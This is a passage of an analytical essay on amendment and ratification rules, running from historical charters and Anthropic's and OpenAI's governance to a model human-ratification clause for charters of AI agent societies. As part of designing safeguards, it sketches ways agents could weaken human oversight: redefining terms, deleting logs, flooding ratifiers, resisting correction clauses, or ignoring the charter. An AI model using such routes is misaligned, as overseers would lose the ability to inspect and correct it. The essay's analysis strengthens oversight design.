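A strict rule may also shift change from the text to the courts. Judges have more freedom to interpret a constitution when politicians would struggle to overrule them by amending it. Tsebelis cites Santoni and Zucchini's study of Italy's Constitutional Court from 1956 to 1992, which found that the court disputed the constitutionality of laws more often when the positions of the parties needed for an amendment made agreement harder. A constitution's meaning can therefore change a good deal while its amendment rate stays low.

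### From national constitutions to other charters

Comparisons between countries can misstate how much strict rules reduce amendment, because countries do not get their rules at random. A society that dislikes constitutional change may adopt a strict rule and amend rarely, but it might have amended just as rarely under a lax one. Contiades and Fotiadou raise this possibility when they ask whether a country's amendment culture produces its amendment rules. In that case, a comparison would exaggerate the effect of the rules. It would understate the effect if drafters chose strict rules because they expected strong pressure for change.

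Following the same countries over time helps a little in separating the effect of amendment rules from that of attitudes to amendment, because a country's attitudes probably change slowly. But a legislature that splits into more parties may find it harder to agree on an amendment under any rule.

An organisation or a group of AI agents also differs from a state in ways that could change the size of the effect. Blake and colleagues say it is unclear whether their theory applies even to non-democracies or international agreements. In a parliament, a two-thirds rule often gives the opposition a veto, but agents running on the same model may have no opposition among them. However, ratification by a human board could limit amendment more than a referendum does. The voters in a referendum are largely the people who elected the legislature, while the board may want quite different things from the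 agents.

The national figures also count all amendments, whether or not they were improvements, so a low rate could mean that a rule blocks useful updates as well as harmful changes.

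## How an outside veto can be overridden, replaced or bypassed

Counts of amendments omit changes made by other means. If a ratifier refuses its consent, the members can replace the whole charter or stop following the part they dislike. Some charters also contain an override procedure that lets an amendment take effect without the ratifier's consent. An outside body that seems to hold a veto may have only a right to advance notice.

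### Replacing the charter: the American Constitution of 1787

The Articles of Confederation were the first constitution of the United States. Under Article XIII, Congress had to agree to any alteration, and the legislatures of all thirteen states then had to confirm it. This rule covered every article, including Article XIII, so changing the rule required the same approval.

The states never ratified an amendment to the Articles of Confederation. Congress most wanted one that would let it collect a 5% duty on imports, since it could not levy taxes and the states often failed to pay what it requested. Rhode Island rejected the duty in 1782. Congress proposed a new version in 1783, and by the end of 1786 only New York was still blocking it.

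In February 1787 Congress called a convention in Philadelphia "for the sole and express purpose" of revising the Articles of Confederation. The delegates wrote a new constitution instead. Under its Article VII, it would take effect once conventions in nine states had ratified it, though only among the states that did. This reduced the number of states that had to consent from thirteen to nine. The delegates also moved the decision from the state legislatures to conventions elected by voters in each state, because the legislatures stood to lose power to a national government.

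New Hampshire became the ninth state to ratify the US Constitution in June 1788, and the new government started work the following spring with eleven states. North Carolina joined that November. Rhode Island held out until May 1790, when its convention ratified by 34 votes to 32. Days earlier, the US Senate had passed a bill to cut off trade with the state.

James Madison, a leading delegate, answered the charge of illegality in *The Federalist*, the essays he wrote with Alexander Hamilton and John Jay to win support for the Constitution. He thought it absurd that a state with a sixtieth of the population could decide the fate of the other twelve. He also suggested that when one party breaks a treaty, the others may treat it as void, and every state had at some point broken the Articles. His complaint about population is a good objection to the unanimity rule, but all thirteen states had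 accepted that rule. His argument about breaches would justify abandoning almost any charter, since few organisations keep all their own rules.

The replacement still needed wide support. Congress passed the text on to the states, and twelve legislatures called conventions, so most of the ratifiers helped remove their own veto. Only the hold-outs lost theirs against their will. The new Constitution did not bind them until they joined, but the old charter was no use to them once the other states had left it. The EU's Fiscal Compact was easier on hold-outs because it left the existing treaties in force for everyone.

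Rhode Island's veto was strong as long as the other states wanted to keep the Articles of Confederation. Once they preferred to start again, Rhode Island could only threaten to stay out, and a small state surrounded by a new customs union could not stay out for long.

### Changing the practice: the Prayer Book of 1928

The Book of Common Prayer of 1662 fixed the Church of England's forms of worship by law. Changing it took the same two stages, although it is not a charter. From 1919 the Church's own assembly could pass measures with the force of law if both Houses of Parliament approved and the monarch assented. Parliament could accept or reject a measure but could not amend it.

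In July 1927 the assembly approved a revised book by 34 votes to 4 among the bishops, 253 to 37 among the clergy and 230 to 92 among the laity. The House of Lords approved it in December, but the Commons rejected it the next day by 238 votes to 205. Many MPs thought that the new communion service and the rules for keeping consecrated bread and wine for the sick brought the Church too close to Roman Catholicism. The bishops revised the text to meet these objections, but the Commons rejected it again in June 1928, by 266 votes to 220.

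The Church then published the book anyway, with a note that publication did not mean it was authorised for use in churches. In July 1929 the bishops of the southern province resolved that, for the time being, they would not regard clergy as disloyal to the Church for using it. Many parishes adopted parts of it.

Parliament's veto failed because Parliament had no part in enforcing the rule. Bishops were responsible for discipline and could usually stop a prosecution in the church courts. So the bishops, who had asked for the amendment, also decided what happened to anyone who acted as if it had passed. Parliament could have legislated against them, but MPs showed little interest in policing thousands of parishes.

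The new services were tolerated but remained unlawful, and clergy who preferred the 1662 book could rely on the law. Parliament eventually resolved this by giving up most of its control. A measure of 1965 allowed alternative services, and another of 1974 let the Church authorise services itself by two-thirds majorities, as long as the 1662 book stayed available.

The bishops had a fair case. Their own assembly had twice supported the book, and many of the MPs voting on it did not belong to the Church. But more than a quarter of the assembly's lay members had voted against it in 1927, and Parliament was the only outside body that could protect that minority. The UN's informal change to the rule on abstentions is easier to justify because the states that held the veto accepted it.

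### An override: Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Its purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. In 2023 it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five trustees with no financial stake in the company. The trust holds Class T shares, which at first let it elect one of the five directors and would later let it elect a majority.

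The trustees do not run Anthropic, and the 2023 design gave them advance notice of certain major actions but no right to approve them. The trust resembles a ratifier mainly when somebody wants to change its powers. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who worked on the design as the company's outside lawyers, describes three ways to change those powers.

- The trustees and the stockholders can agree on a change.
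- The trustees and the directors can agree on one, but only until the trust gains the power to elect a majority of the board. After that, the trustees and their own appointees could otherwise have rewritten the trust's powers between them.
- A large enough supermajority of stockholders can make the change without the trustees.

Anthropic called the stockholders' route a "failsafe" and planned to raise the required supermajority as the trust's power grew. The *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* page on Longterm Wiki, a database with automated fact-checking, gives a threshold of 75% of certain voting stock until November 2025. The alternative depended on majorities among the founders and the holders of preferred stock, the kind venture investors usually buy.

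The company's charter, its certificate of incorporation, also required three quarters of the directors to support any charter amendment that changed the trust's position, which meant four votes on a board of five. Once the trust had elected three directors, the other two would need the support of at least two of those three. This gave the trust some indirect protection, although directors do not take orders from whoever elected them.

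*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that by autumn 2026 the certificate contained no override. Converting Class T into ordinary stock required the trust's consent as well as supermajorities of other classes. The pseudonymous writer loops inferred that any means of overruling the trustees must be in the trust agreement, which was then secret. This is plausible because Delaware law gives a class of shares its own vote on any charter amendment that would harm that class's powers. Stockholders who wanted to act without the trustees would need a rule that binds the trust itself.

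Secrecy was a separate weakness, because outsiders could not tell how strong the trust was. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article, made this criticism on 22 October. Anthropic filed for a stock market listing four days later, and *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists the trust and founder agreements among the documents it made public.

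### The share classes of 2026

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) divides the company's common stock into five classes. The amended version of 17 November kept this division, and the share sale closed three days later.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and others | One vote per share on general matters |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |
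| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose |
| T | The trust (one share) | The election and removal of a majority of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |

The founders' votes no longer depend on how much of Anthropic they own. In *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Lichtenberg (2026) explains that new stock cannot dilute the founders' Class F shares. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote these shares, the votes follow those of the Class A holders. Class F disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained at Anthropic for 90 days, while Class T has no end date.

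*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. The filing's cover pages partly support this. They give the founders a majority of the general vote and the employees a separate class for a few matters, which *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) calls "specified protections". Giving employees a say over the trust's powers would be a natural use for such a class.

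But the cover pages do not list the matters on which employees vote, and under their terms the founders' share does not count in elections for the trust's directors. The founders therefore cannot replace those directors in an ordinary election, even with every employee's support. They would have to change or remove the trust's powers. Mowshowitz's reading is plausible, but it depends on whether Class E covers such a change and what majority the change requires.

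Anthropic has at least prepared for the loss of the Class T share. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, quotes the filing's aim to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". If someone with no commitment to the company's mission obtained the share, the directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions.

Suppose stockholders could overrule the trustees with 75% of the general vote. Class A has only 49.9%, so investors could not reach that threshold without the founders. The founders would start with 50.1% and need another 24.9 points, or just under half of the Class A vote. In 2023 the failsafe mainly protected investors against the trustees. Under these assumptions, stockholders could use it only with the support of the founders, one of whom is the chief executive whom the board supervises.

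The trustees can also weaken their own position by leaving a power unused. In early October 2026 the trust was entitled to four of the seven board seats, but one had been empty since May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three others. According to loops, the chief executive breaks ties, so the trust's directors could not win a vote on their own.

### The arguments for and against an override

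Anthropic defended the failsafe by calling the trust an experiment. It argued that people rarely design such an arrangement correctly at the first attempt, and that trustees might refuse to give up powers that had turned out to be harmful. The threshold was to rise as the company gained experience, because it would need fewer corrections and the stakes would be higher.

The trustees are also hard to hold to account. The company chose the original five, but since then the trustees have chosen their own successors, after consulting the directors and the chief executive. In July 2026, they appointed Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve. Trustees serve one-year terms, but nobody outside the trust votes on whether they stay. The company and some large, long-standing stockholders can go to court to enforce the trust's terms. This helps against a trustee who breaks the terms, but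 much less against one who follows them and has poor judgement.

However, an override gives the final decision to the stockholders, whom the trust is meant to restrain. Anthropic created the trust because stockholders can elect, remove and sue directors, while members of the public can do none of these things, even though AI may do them great harm. Suppose the directors delay a profitable model because they doubt that it is safe. The stockholders who would lose money from the delay could also take away the trust's power to choose those directors.

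An override can have this effect without being used. British chartered bodies drop amendments that they expect the Privy Council to refuse. Trustees who expect stockholders to overrule them have a similar reason to give way early, and outsiders would not see them do it.

A narrower remedy for bad trustees is to let someone dismiss them but still require their successors' consent to any amendment. This would answer the complaint about accountability better than an override does, because a change would still need a second judgement. But it would offer little protection if the people who dismissed the trustees could also choose their replacements. When the UN General Assembly gave China's seat to Beijing, it transferred an unchanged veto to a different government.

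Some way to override the veto of a still untested body seems reasonable. The case for it weakens if one group with a financial interest in the outcome supplies most of the votes, because a supermajority is then not evidence that people with different interests agree.

### Notice in place of consent: OpenAI's undertakings

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In October 2025 it turned its commercial business into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit still controls. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had reviewed the plan because they oversee charities. Each agreed not to object after OpenAI made a set of commitments.

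Under the memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with the nonprofit, the company needs the nonprofit's written approval to change the article that states the mission, amend the company's governance guidelines, or create most new kinds of shares that can vote for directors. It also needs that approval for changes to the charter or bylaws that would particularly harm the nonprofit's Class N shares.

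The drafters also guarded against replacement of the charter. Harmful charter changes need approval even if they come about through a merger, and so does a sale of the company or its material assets. Without these rules, the directors could leave the charter untouched and move the business to a new company with a different one, much as the American states replaced the Articles of Confederation instead of amending them.

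The nonprofit can end these powers itself, however, because they last only while it holds the Class N shares, and its own board decides whether to keep those shares. Its independence is also limited, because most of its directors may also be directors of the company. The undertakings require only two of the nonprofit's directors, including the chair of its safety and security committee, to be off the company's board within a year of the change. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties, but they may still ratify for the nonprofit what they approved for the company.

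The attorneys general are further outside, and their powers are weaker. The nonprofit must give California at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of the following:

- a change in who controls the company;
- a change to the mission in the company's charter;
- a charter amendment that would end the nonprofit's sole right to appoint directors, or materially reduce the rights of its Class N shares;
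- a move of either headquarters out of California.

The notice must include all the material facts; otherwise it does not count as filed and the 21 days do not start. The Attorney General may hire experts to review a major transaction, and the nonprofit must pay the reasonable cost. The nonprofit must also give advance notice of material changes to the authority of its safety and security committee, which can halt the release of a model, but the memorandum does not set a number of days for this notice.

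The memorandum does not require the Attorney General's approval for the change. After receiving a notice, officials can ask for more information, object privately or publicly, and try to negotiate. If that fails, they can sue. Disputes about the memorandum's terms go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and the Attorney General kept all other legal rights, including those that come from supervising charities. But a judge, unlike a ratifier, would want a legal reason to stop the change.

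Delaware's position is similar but less detailed. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance" among the conditions, but doesn't specify a notice period or a remedy. The state's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a Delaware nonprofit, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity, so the office has grounds to sue if it thinks the nonprofit's directors are betraying the mission.

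If an outside party is too busy or reluctant to act, a ratification requirement protects the existing rule but a notice requirement does not. A permanent member of the Security Council can stop a UN Charter amendment by doing nothing. If California's Attorney General does nothing for 21 days, the nonprofit can consent and the change can go ahead.

Still, these offices have influenced OpenAI without a formal veto. OpenAI first proposed ending the nonprofit's oversight of the commercial business, but dropped that part of the plan after what the Delaware department describes as engagement and prompting by the two attorneys general. The threat of a lawsuit was probably more effective because OpenAI wanted to complete a large financial transaction without legal doubt. Delaware's review of the original plan and its replacement lasted more than a year and involved independent lawyers and financial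 advisers. Officials could not repeat that work in 21 days, although they could ask a court for more time.

### How to test a ratification rule

Most of these weaknesses can be found by asking whether a ratification rule covers amendments to itself, who appoints and removes the ratifier, and who can act without the ratifier's consent. The table applies these questions to the cases above.

| Outside actor | Does the rule protect itself? | Who chooses the actor? | Who can act without its consent? |
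|---|---|---|---|
| State legislatures under the Articles | Yes | The voters of each state | Nobody lawfully, but conventions in nine states did |
| Parliament, for the Prayer Book | Yes, since only Parliament could change the procedure | Voters, for the House of Commons | Nobody lawfully, but clergy did with the bishops' tolerance |
| Anthropic's trust, as designed in 2023 | Only in part, because of the override | The trustees, after consulting the company | A large enough supermajority of stockholders |
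| OpenAI's nonprofit | Yes, while it keeps its Class N shares | Its own board | Nobody on the listed matters, while it keeps those shares |
| California's Attorney General | Yes for the duty to give notice, since both sides must agree to end the memorandum | California's voters | OpenAI, after 21 days' notice |

The state legislatures and Parliament had the strongest formal vetoes, yet both lost. The rules requiring their consent could not be changed without it, the people who wanted change did not appoint them, and no lawful procedure bypassed them. Any account of who can act without consent therefore has to include people who would break the rule and get away with it. Whether they could do so depended in the Church of England on who enforced the rule, and in America on how much the other states would lose by abandoning the charter.

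Royal charters are hard to abandon. The members of the Royal College of Pharmacy could found a new association and write any rules they liked without asking the Privy Council, but the new body would have no royal charter and could not take the College's name or property.

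## How a human ratification clause for a society of AI agents could be written

In 2026 three papers proposed charters for groups of AI agents in which humans control changes to the most important rules. In one, only humans write those rules. In the other two, a human must approve a change that others have already accepted. All three describe designs rather than working systems.

### Who may amend what

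*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) gives agents no power to amend the constitution. It is designed for agents that have different owners and trade with one another. Its rules are smart contracts, which are programs that run automatically on a blockchain (a shared public ledger). The agents vote on operating rules, such as how to divide up a project and how much to spend on each part. Humans write the founding contracts, which set the economy's purpose and hard limits, and the procedural contracts, which govern voting, work and discipline, and the agents cannot amend either kind.

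Before each operating rule takes effect, software checks whether it stays within budget, asks for work that agents can do, respects the separation of powers and contains tasks that fit together. Ruan and Zhang conclude that agents cannot pass an unconstitutional rule, but this is true only of faults that the four tests can find. Agents could, for example, split a project into thousands of tiny contracts that all passed the tests, leaving humans with more records than they could read.

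A human Override Panel amends the constitution. It needs a quorum of at least five, and Ruan and Zhang recommend seven. Each member puts down a deposit, which the panel can take away by a two-thirds vote (four of five members, or five of seven). Nobody linked to a participating agent may serve, and no member may be the sole approver of more than two decisions of the same type in a row.

The deposits are meant to make bribery too expensive. Together they equal the value of the project, so bribing two thirds of the panel would cost 67–80% of that value. But someone who could steal the whole value would still make a profit. A constitutional amendment also affects every later project, so it could be worth far more to a briber than the deposits.

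AgentCity's agents have no vote on constitutional amendments, and nobody outside its panel has to ratify them. The panel could therefore weaken human oversight as easily as strengthen it.

Ruan and Zhang planned to test the design in 40 runs with 200 agents each. By the April 2026 version of the paper, they had done pilot studies with five agents, and the 40 runs were still in progress. A program following fixed rules plays the part of the human panel, so even complete results would not show how people would use the power to amend.

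*Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) gives the agents more say. Its main example is a fictional office building where agents represent the electricity grid, the building's operator and the tenants, and another agent manages the carbon budget. An ordinary rule keeps rooms between 21 and 26°C in summer. The tenants' agent may raise the upper limit by one degree in return for payment, as long as it logs its consent. An entrenched rule sets an absolute ceiling of 28°C in occupied rooms. Changing that ceiling requires notice, the consent of every class of party and human sign-off.

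The ceiling protects people who take no part in the bargaining, some of whom may be especially vulnerable to heat. In the example, the operator's agent offers to let the building warm up to cut power use by 150 kW. Every command must pass a checking program, which predicts a peak of 27.5°C and adds one degree in case the prediction is wrong. The total of 28.5°C is above the 28°C ceiling, so the program blocks the command. The agent then offers a cut of 120 kW with a predicted peak of 26.9°C, and the program accepts it. The operator's and tenants' agents could not have agreed to exceed the ceiling at any price.

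*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) describes a longer procedure. Amendments go through an organisation whose voters include human owners, investors and agent-run enterprises. Software rejects any proposal that breaks a core safety rule, and specialised agents assess the rest. A human board drawn from the NetX Foundation, the organisation behind the design, then decides whether to ratify.

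Ruan illustrates this with an invented dispute at a bank. An agent holds up a payment of €340,000 because of a critical press report from 2023, although the recipient says the problem has since been fixed. Three human reviewers find that the agent applied the rule correctly but that the rule is too strict. They approve the payment and recommend an exception for such cases. The amendment then goes through a 48-hour review and three automated checks before the board signs it.

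### An assembly that needs nobody's consent

In *Internal vs. External*, Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026) studied agents that could amend their whole constitution by majority vote. Each group had six agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. The constitution started blank. Every ten turns, each agent could propose up to two amendments, and those that won a majority bound the whole group.

The researchers compared these groups with groups that had no constitution and with groups under a fixed constitution that a search program had developed. The agents played three games: gathering resources on a grid, paying into a shared pool and trading. The score, which had a maximum of about 0.60, combined output, survival and harm.

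In the shared-pool game, the fixed constitution scored 0.472 and the agents' own rules scored 0.376. The fixed constitution also did better on the grid, and there was no significant difference in trading. But the search program had developed the pool rules for a game in which each token contributed became 1.5 tokens. When the researchers changed this to 0.75, contributions lost value, yet the fixed rules still required agents to contribute everything they had. The fixed constitution then scored 0.477, worse than both the agents' own rules, at 0.536, and no constitution. This is a good reason to let agents adjust their operating rules, since they may notice that conditions have changed before anyone else does.

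The results are much weaker evidence about oversight. The fixed constitution included a rule that agents pay a token to punish anyone who contributed too little, and no group of agents proposed such a rule in 30 runs. Niranjani and colleagues infer that self-governing groups are reluctant to punish their own members. If so, agents might also be reluctant to keep a clause that lets humans correct them. But paying to punish was a move in the shared-pool game, which made up only ten of the 30 runs, and one of the agent-written rules that the paper quotes does impose a 5% penalty for low contributions.

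The experiment also included no human powers that the agents could keep or delete. An overseer removed the weakest agent every ten turns, but this was a part of the game that no amendment could stop. A more direct test would start with a charter that lets humans shut agents down, and compare groups that need human consent to change the charter with groups that do not.

A dissenter inside the assembly is unlikely to replace outside consent. *Can AI agents make law?* (2026) describes another group of six agents voting on a constitution, one of which played an adversary called the Hegemon. The Hegemon voted against 94% of provisions when one model played the role, but for every provision when Mistral's model did. Under majority rule, a single vote against also cannot defeat a provision by itself.

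| Design | What agents can change by themselves | Who changes the protected rules |
|---|---|---|
| AgentCity | Operating rules that pass the software's tests | A human panel, without the agents |
| Ghoroghi's building | Ordinary rules, with the consent of the parties they bind | Every class of party, with human sign-off |
| Ruan's social contract | The terms of individual projects, within the charter | A mixed organisation of humans and agent enterprises, then a human board |
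| Niranjani and colleagues' experiment | The whole constitution | There are none |

### Exclusion, ratification or annulment

Drafters who want human control over an oversight clause can bar the agents from amending it, let them adopt amendments that take effect only if humans ratify them, or let them amend it and give humans the power to annul the amendments.

Exclusion, which bars agents from passing any amendment, is the simplest option and prevents them from passing a bad one. But a clause that no longer fits the agents' work stays unchanged until the humans notice. Exclusion also leaves the humans unchecked, as in AgentCity. Ratification requires both agents and humans to agree, so neither can weaken the clause alone.

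Annulment lets an amendment take effect before humans decide whether to reject it. Canada's constitution of 1867 let the federal government annul a provincial law within a year of receiving it, but the law was valid until it was annulled. The government used this power 112 times, most recently in 1943. A year was tolerable for most provincial laws, but it would be far too long for an amendment that stopped humans from shutting agents down. Even a few minutes might be too long, because the humans would need the agents' cooperation, or some other means of control, to enforce the annulment.

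Some blockchain organisations avoid this problem by delaying the effect of a vote. Members of decentralised autonomous organisations often vote through smart contracts that carry out the result automatically. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) counts eleven such systems that let a particular authority cancel a proposal after the vote but before it runs. In one case, the authority saved an organisation's treasury by cancelling a proposal that the majority had passed. The proposal would have gone ahead if the authority had not acted.

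Other DAOs vote outside the blockchain and rely on someone they trust to carry out the result. That person can block a proposal by doing nothing, which is how a ratifier's veto normally works. This suggests that the computers running AI agents should load a new version of the charter only if the ratifiers have signed it. Otherwise, the agents may start to follow an amendment before the ratifiers have approved it. Ghoroghi similarly argues that entrenchment is meaningless if someone can silently alter the enforcement software.

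### Which text to protect

A ratification clause should cover changes to itself, as the British royal charters do, and changes to the definitions that the protected rules depend on. Suppose the 100 agents' charter lets humans inspect "the agents' work". If 51 agents can define "work" as finished products, they can exempt their drafts and messages from inspection without amending the oversight clause.

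Ghoroghi's temperature ceiling of 28°C depends on the margin that the checking program adds for possible error. The program blocked a plan with a predicted peak of 27.5°C because it added a full degree. With the same ceiling but a margin of 0.4 degrees, the plan would have come to 27.9°C and passed the ceiling test, although it would still have broken the ordinary comfort rule. The program recalculates the margin every week from its own past errors, so asking humans to ratify each new figure would be impractical, and it makes more sense to protect the method of calculation.

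An ordinary rule can also undermine a protected one. For example, the agents could leave the right to inspect logs intact but pass a rule that deletes all logs after an hour. The charter therefore needs to forbid other rules from reducing the protected powers. It is better for an independent arbitrator to decide whether a rule does this than for the agents or the human board to decide. The agents could approve their own rules, which would make the ban worthless, and the board could claim a veto over almost any rule, since most rules affect oversight a little.

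Protecting the whole charter would avoid these arguments, but even trivial corrections would then need ratification, as they do at the UN. The agents can usually be free to change their rules on sharing out tasks or scheduling meetings without human ratification.

### Amendments that strengthen oversight

One-way ratification requires outside consent only to weaken a clause. This saves the ratifiers some work and lets useful additions take effect sooner, though the agents must still adopt them. In Ghoroghi's building, every class of party must consent to any change in the temperature ceiling, so the operator could block a reduction from 28°C to 27°C that the tenants wanted. A one-way rule could remove the operator's veto over the reduction while keeping the tenants' veto over an increase.

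It is often unclear whether an amendment strengthens or weakens oversight, unlike with temperatures, where it is clear which direction protects the occupants. An amendment that made agents ask a human before every action would seem to strengthen the clause, but the humans might receive so many requests that they approved them all without reading them. Another might give humans a new power to inspect messages and, in the same sentence, restrict their access to logs.

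The agents should not decide which amendments count as strengthening. The US Voting Rights Act dealt with a similar problem. Until 2013, states and counties with a history of discrimination had to submit every change in their voting rules to the federal government or a court, which decided whether the change could take effect. From 1976, a main test was whether the change would leave minority voters worse off.

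The charter could count an amendment as strengthening only if it adds a human power and leaves all existing wording unchanged. It could also provide that no added power limits an older one. Ratifiers could still have a short period to object, since they may have good reasons to, for instance if the new power would let one company inspect another's agents.

### What silence means

ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the internet's domain names, treats silence as consent for ordinary changes to its bylaws but not for fundamental ones. Its board votes on the changes, and a body outside the board, the Empowered Community, can block them. The community consists of five groups that represent governments, internet users and the organisations responsible for domain names and addresses. Under Article 25 of the bylaws, an ordinary change takes effect unless the community rejects it. A change to a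 "Fundamental Bylaw", such as the one on ICANN's mission, needs the community's approval. At least three groups must support it and no more than one may object, so the change fails if three groups do nothing.

The same division would suit a society of agents. If silence means consent, the humans have to read every amendment before the deadline, and a hundred agents could adopt more amendments in a day than a board could read in a year. A harmful one might pass because nobody had read it. Silence should therefore mean refusal for anything that could weaken oversight. It can count as consent for narrowly defined additions to human powers, where a missed deadline would do less harm.

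### Deadlines and repeated proposals

If silence means refusal, the charter should set a deadline after which an unanswered amendment fails. In 1789 the US Congress proposed an amendment that delays any change in its members' pay until after the next election. Congress set no deadline, and the amendment took effect in 1992, when enough states had ratified it. Agents may change much faster than Congress. An amendment that was harmless when the agents adopted it could be dangerous five years later, when more capable agents are working under the same charter.

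A minimum period is useful too, so that nobody can rush the ratifiers. In Ghoroghi's example, the building has 60 seconds to commit to a power cut, which is reasonable for a decision about one afternoon. Ruan's design allows hours or days for constitutional amendments.

The agents could also keep sending back a refused amendment until the board gave in or made a mistake. Under AgentCity's rules, an operating proposal that fails because too few agents voted may return once, and only with substantive changes. An oversight clause could adapt this rule, but a waiting period is easier to apply because people can disagree about whether a change is substantive.

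### One subject at a time

A single-subject rule stops agents from attaching a cut in oversight to something the ratifiers want. Florida's constitution generally requires amendments proposed by citizen petition to cover only one subject, and the state's Supreme Court checks them before the vote. Amendments proposed by the legislature are exempt from this rule.

The hard part is deciding what counts as one subject, since "relations between agents and humans" could cover almost the whole charter. A more useful test is whether the ratifiers could sensibly accept one part of an amendment and refuse another. Shorter inspection periods and extra work for the board would be separate subjects, because neither depends on the other. A new power to inspect messages and a definition of "message" would count as one subject.

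If the ratifying board could approve only the parts of an amendment it liked, it could rewrite amendments. For example, if the agents offered extra work in exchange for shorter inspections, the board could accept the work and refuse the shorter inspections. The agents would then have adopted something they never agreed to. It is fairer to let the board return the whole amendment so that the agents can vote on each part separately.

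### Who the ratifiers are

A clause requiring human sign-off is incomplete until it specifies who signs. Ghoroghi's building charter does not name this person, and Ghoroghi treats who should set limits such as the ceiling as a question to settle before real use. The agents' principals are an obvious choice, but they may gain from weaker oversight if it makes their agents cheaper to run. The building's occupants would have to live with the heat, and Ghoroghi expects many tenants to be represented by agents they did not choose.

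If principals get one vote for each agent they run, a company that runs 60 of the 100 agents controls the board. Giving each principal one vote avoids this, unless the company divides its agents among several subsidiaries. The charter should therefore count organisations under common ownership as a single principal.

The rules for removing ratifiers matter as much as the rules for appointing them. *Cardano's Voltaire Governance* (2026) describes a blockchain network with a constitutional committee. A new constitution needs 67% of the votes of users' representatives, 51% of the votes of the operators who run the network, and more than 67% of the committee. Replacing the committee takes the same 67% and 51%, but the committee has no vote. The designers excluded the committee to avoid deadlock, and included the operators so that the representatives could not install an obedient committee alone.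 But if the representatives and operators approve a new constitution and the committee refuses it, they already have enough votes to replace the committee, so its veto can only delay them.

Ruan's board has the opposite problem. Its members come from the foundation, and the design gives them no term limits, rotation or outside body to answer to. Ruan acknowledges this and suggests adding independent members and requiring recusal when the foundation's money is at stake, which would help. But Ruan also suggests gradually letting the wider organisation elect the board. Agent-run enterprises vote in that organisation, so the agents would gain influence over the people who are supposed to check them.

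### A model clause

The table sets out a possible clause for the 100-agent charter, with the reason for each part. The board has seven human members, though the exact numbers matter less than the structure.

| Text | Reason |
|---|---|
| 1. The protected text is the oversight clause, this article, the definitions they use and the rules for choosing the board. | A majority of agents could otherwise defeat the oversight clause by changing something it depends on. |
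| 2. No other rule, and no change to the software that enforces the charter, may reduce a human power in the protected text. An independent arbitrator settles disputes, and the disputed change waits until then. | This covers indirect changes, such as deleting logs early, without giving the board a veto over every rule. |
| 3. A change to the protected text takes effect only when 51 agents have adopted it and five board members, including at least one appointed member, have then approved the same wording. | Both sides must agree to the same text. The board can act with two members absent, and the members whom the principals elect cannot approve a change alone. |
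| 4. The board has at least 30 days to consider a change. If it has not approved the change within 90 days, the change fails, and the agents may not adopt a similar one for 180 days. | Nobody can hurry the board, its silence leaves oversight in place, and the agents cannot wear it down with repeated votes. |
| 5. A change that only adds a human power, and leaves the existing wording alone, takes effect 30 days after the agents adopt it. If two board members object before then, it needs approval under paragraph 3. No added power limits an existing one. | Useful additions do not have to wait for a board vote, but two members can stop one that the agents have wrongly described as an addition. |
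| 6. Each change covers one subject. The board may return a change that covers more, but may not approve only part of it. | The agents cannot buy a cut in oversight with an unrelated benefit, and the board cannot rewrite what they adopted. |
| 7. The principals elect five board members, with one vote for each group under common ownership. A named public body appoints the other two to represent people whom the agents' work affects. Members serve staggered three-year terms and stay until someone replaces them. No agent may vote for, nominate or remove a member. | No single owner can control the board by running more agents, people outside the group have a voice, and the agents cannot choose their own ratifier. |

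Suppose all 100 agents vote to limit inspection to finished products. If they amend the definition of "work", the change goes to the board under paragraph 1. If they pass an ordinary rule that hides drafts, paragraph 2 applies, and the rule has no effect while the arbitrator considers it. If they add a new power to inspect finished products and then argue that it replaces the old one, the argument fails under the last sentence of paragraph 5.

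The clause has no override, so the agents cannot get around a board that refuses every change. It also does not let the board add to the humans' powers without the agents' vote. If the principals want the board to have that power, the charter has to grant it separately, which would make the board more like AgentCity's panel.

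## Whether human ratification would protect oversight clauses, and what it would cost

The model clause stops the agents from weakening human oversight on paper, even if all 100 vote to do so. Whether it would also protect oversight in practice depends on an argument with four premises:

1. No weakening of the oversight clause takes effect unless human ratifiers approve it.
2. The ratifiers understand what they approve.
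3. They are independent enough to refuse.
4. The agents do what the written clause requires.

If all four are true, agents can weaken oversight only with free and informed human consent. Otherwise, ratifiers could approve an amendment that weakens oversight because they misunderstand it, or agents could weaken oversight without an amendment by ignoring the charter.

A limited search found no experiment in which human ratifiers faced a majority of AI agents that wanted to amend a charter. The closest was *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), which put people in groups where agents made up from none to three quarters of the members. But its participants were trying to agree on descriptions, not deciding whether to ratify a rule, and only six people were in groups with the highest proportion of agents. The evidence for each premise therefore has to come from studies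 of other tasks.

### Does every weakening need human approval?

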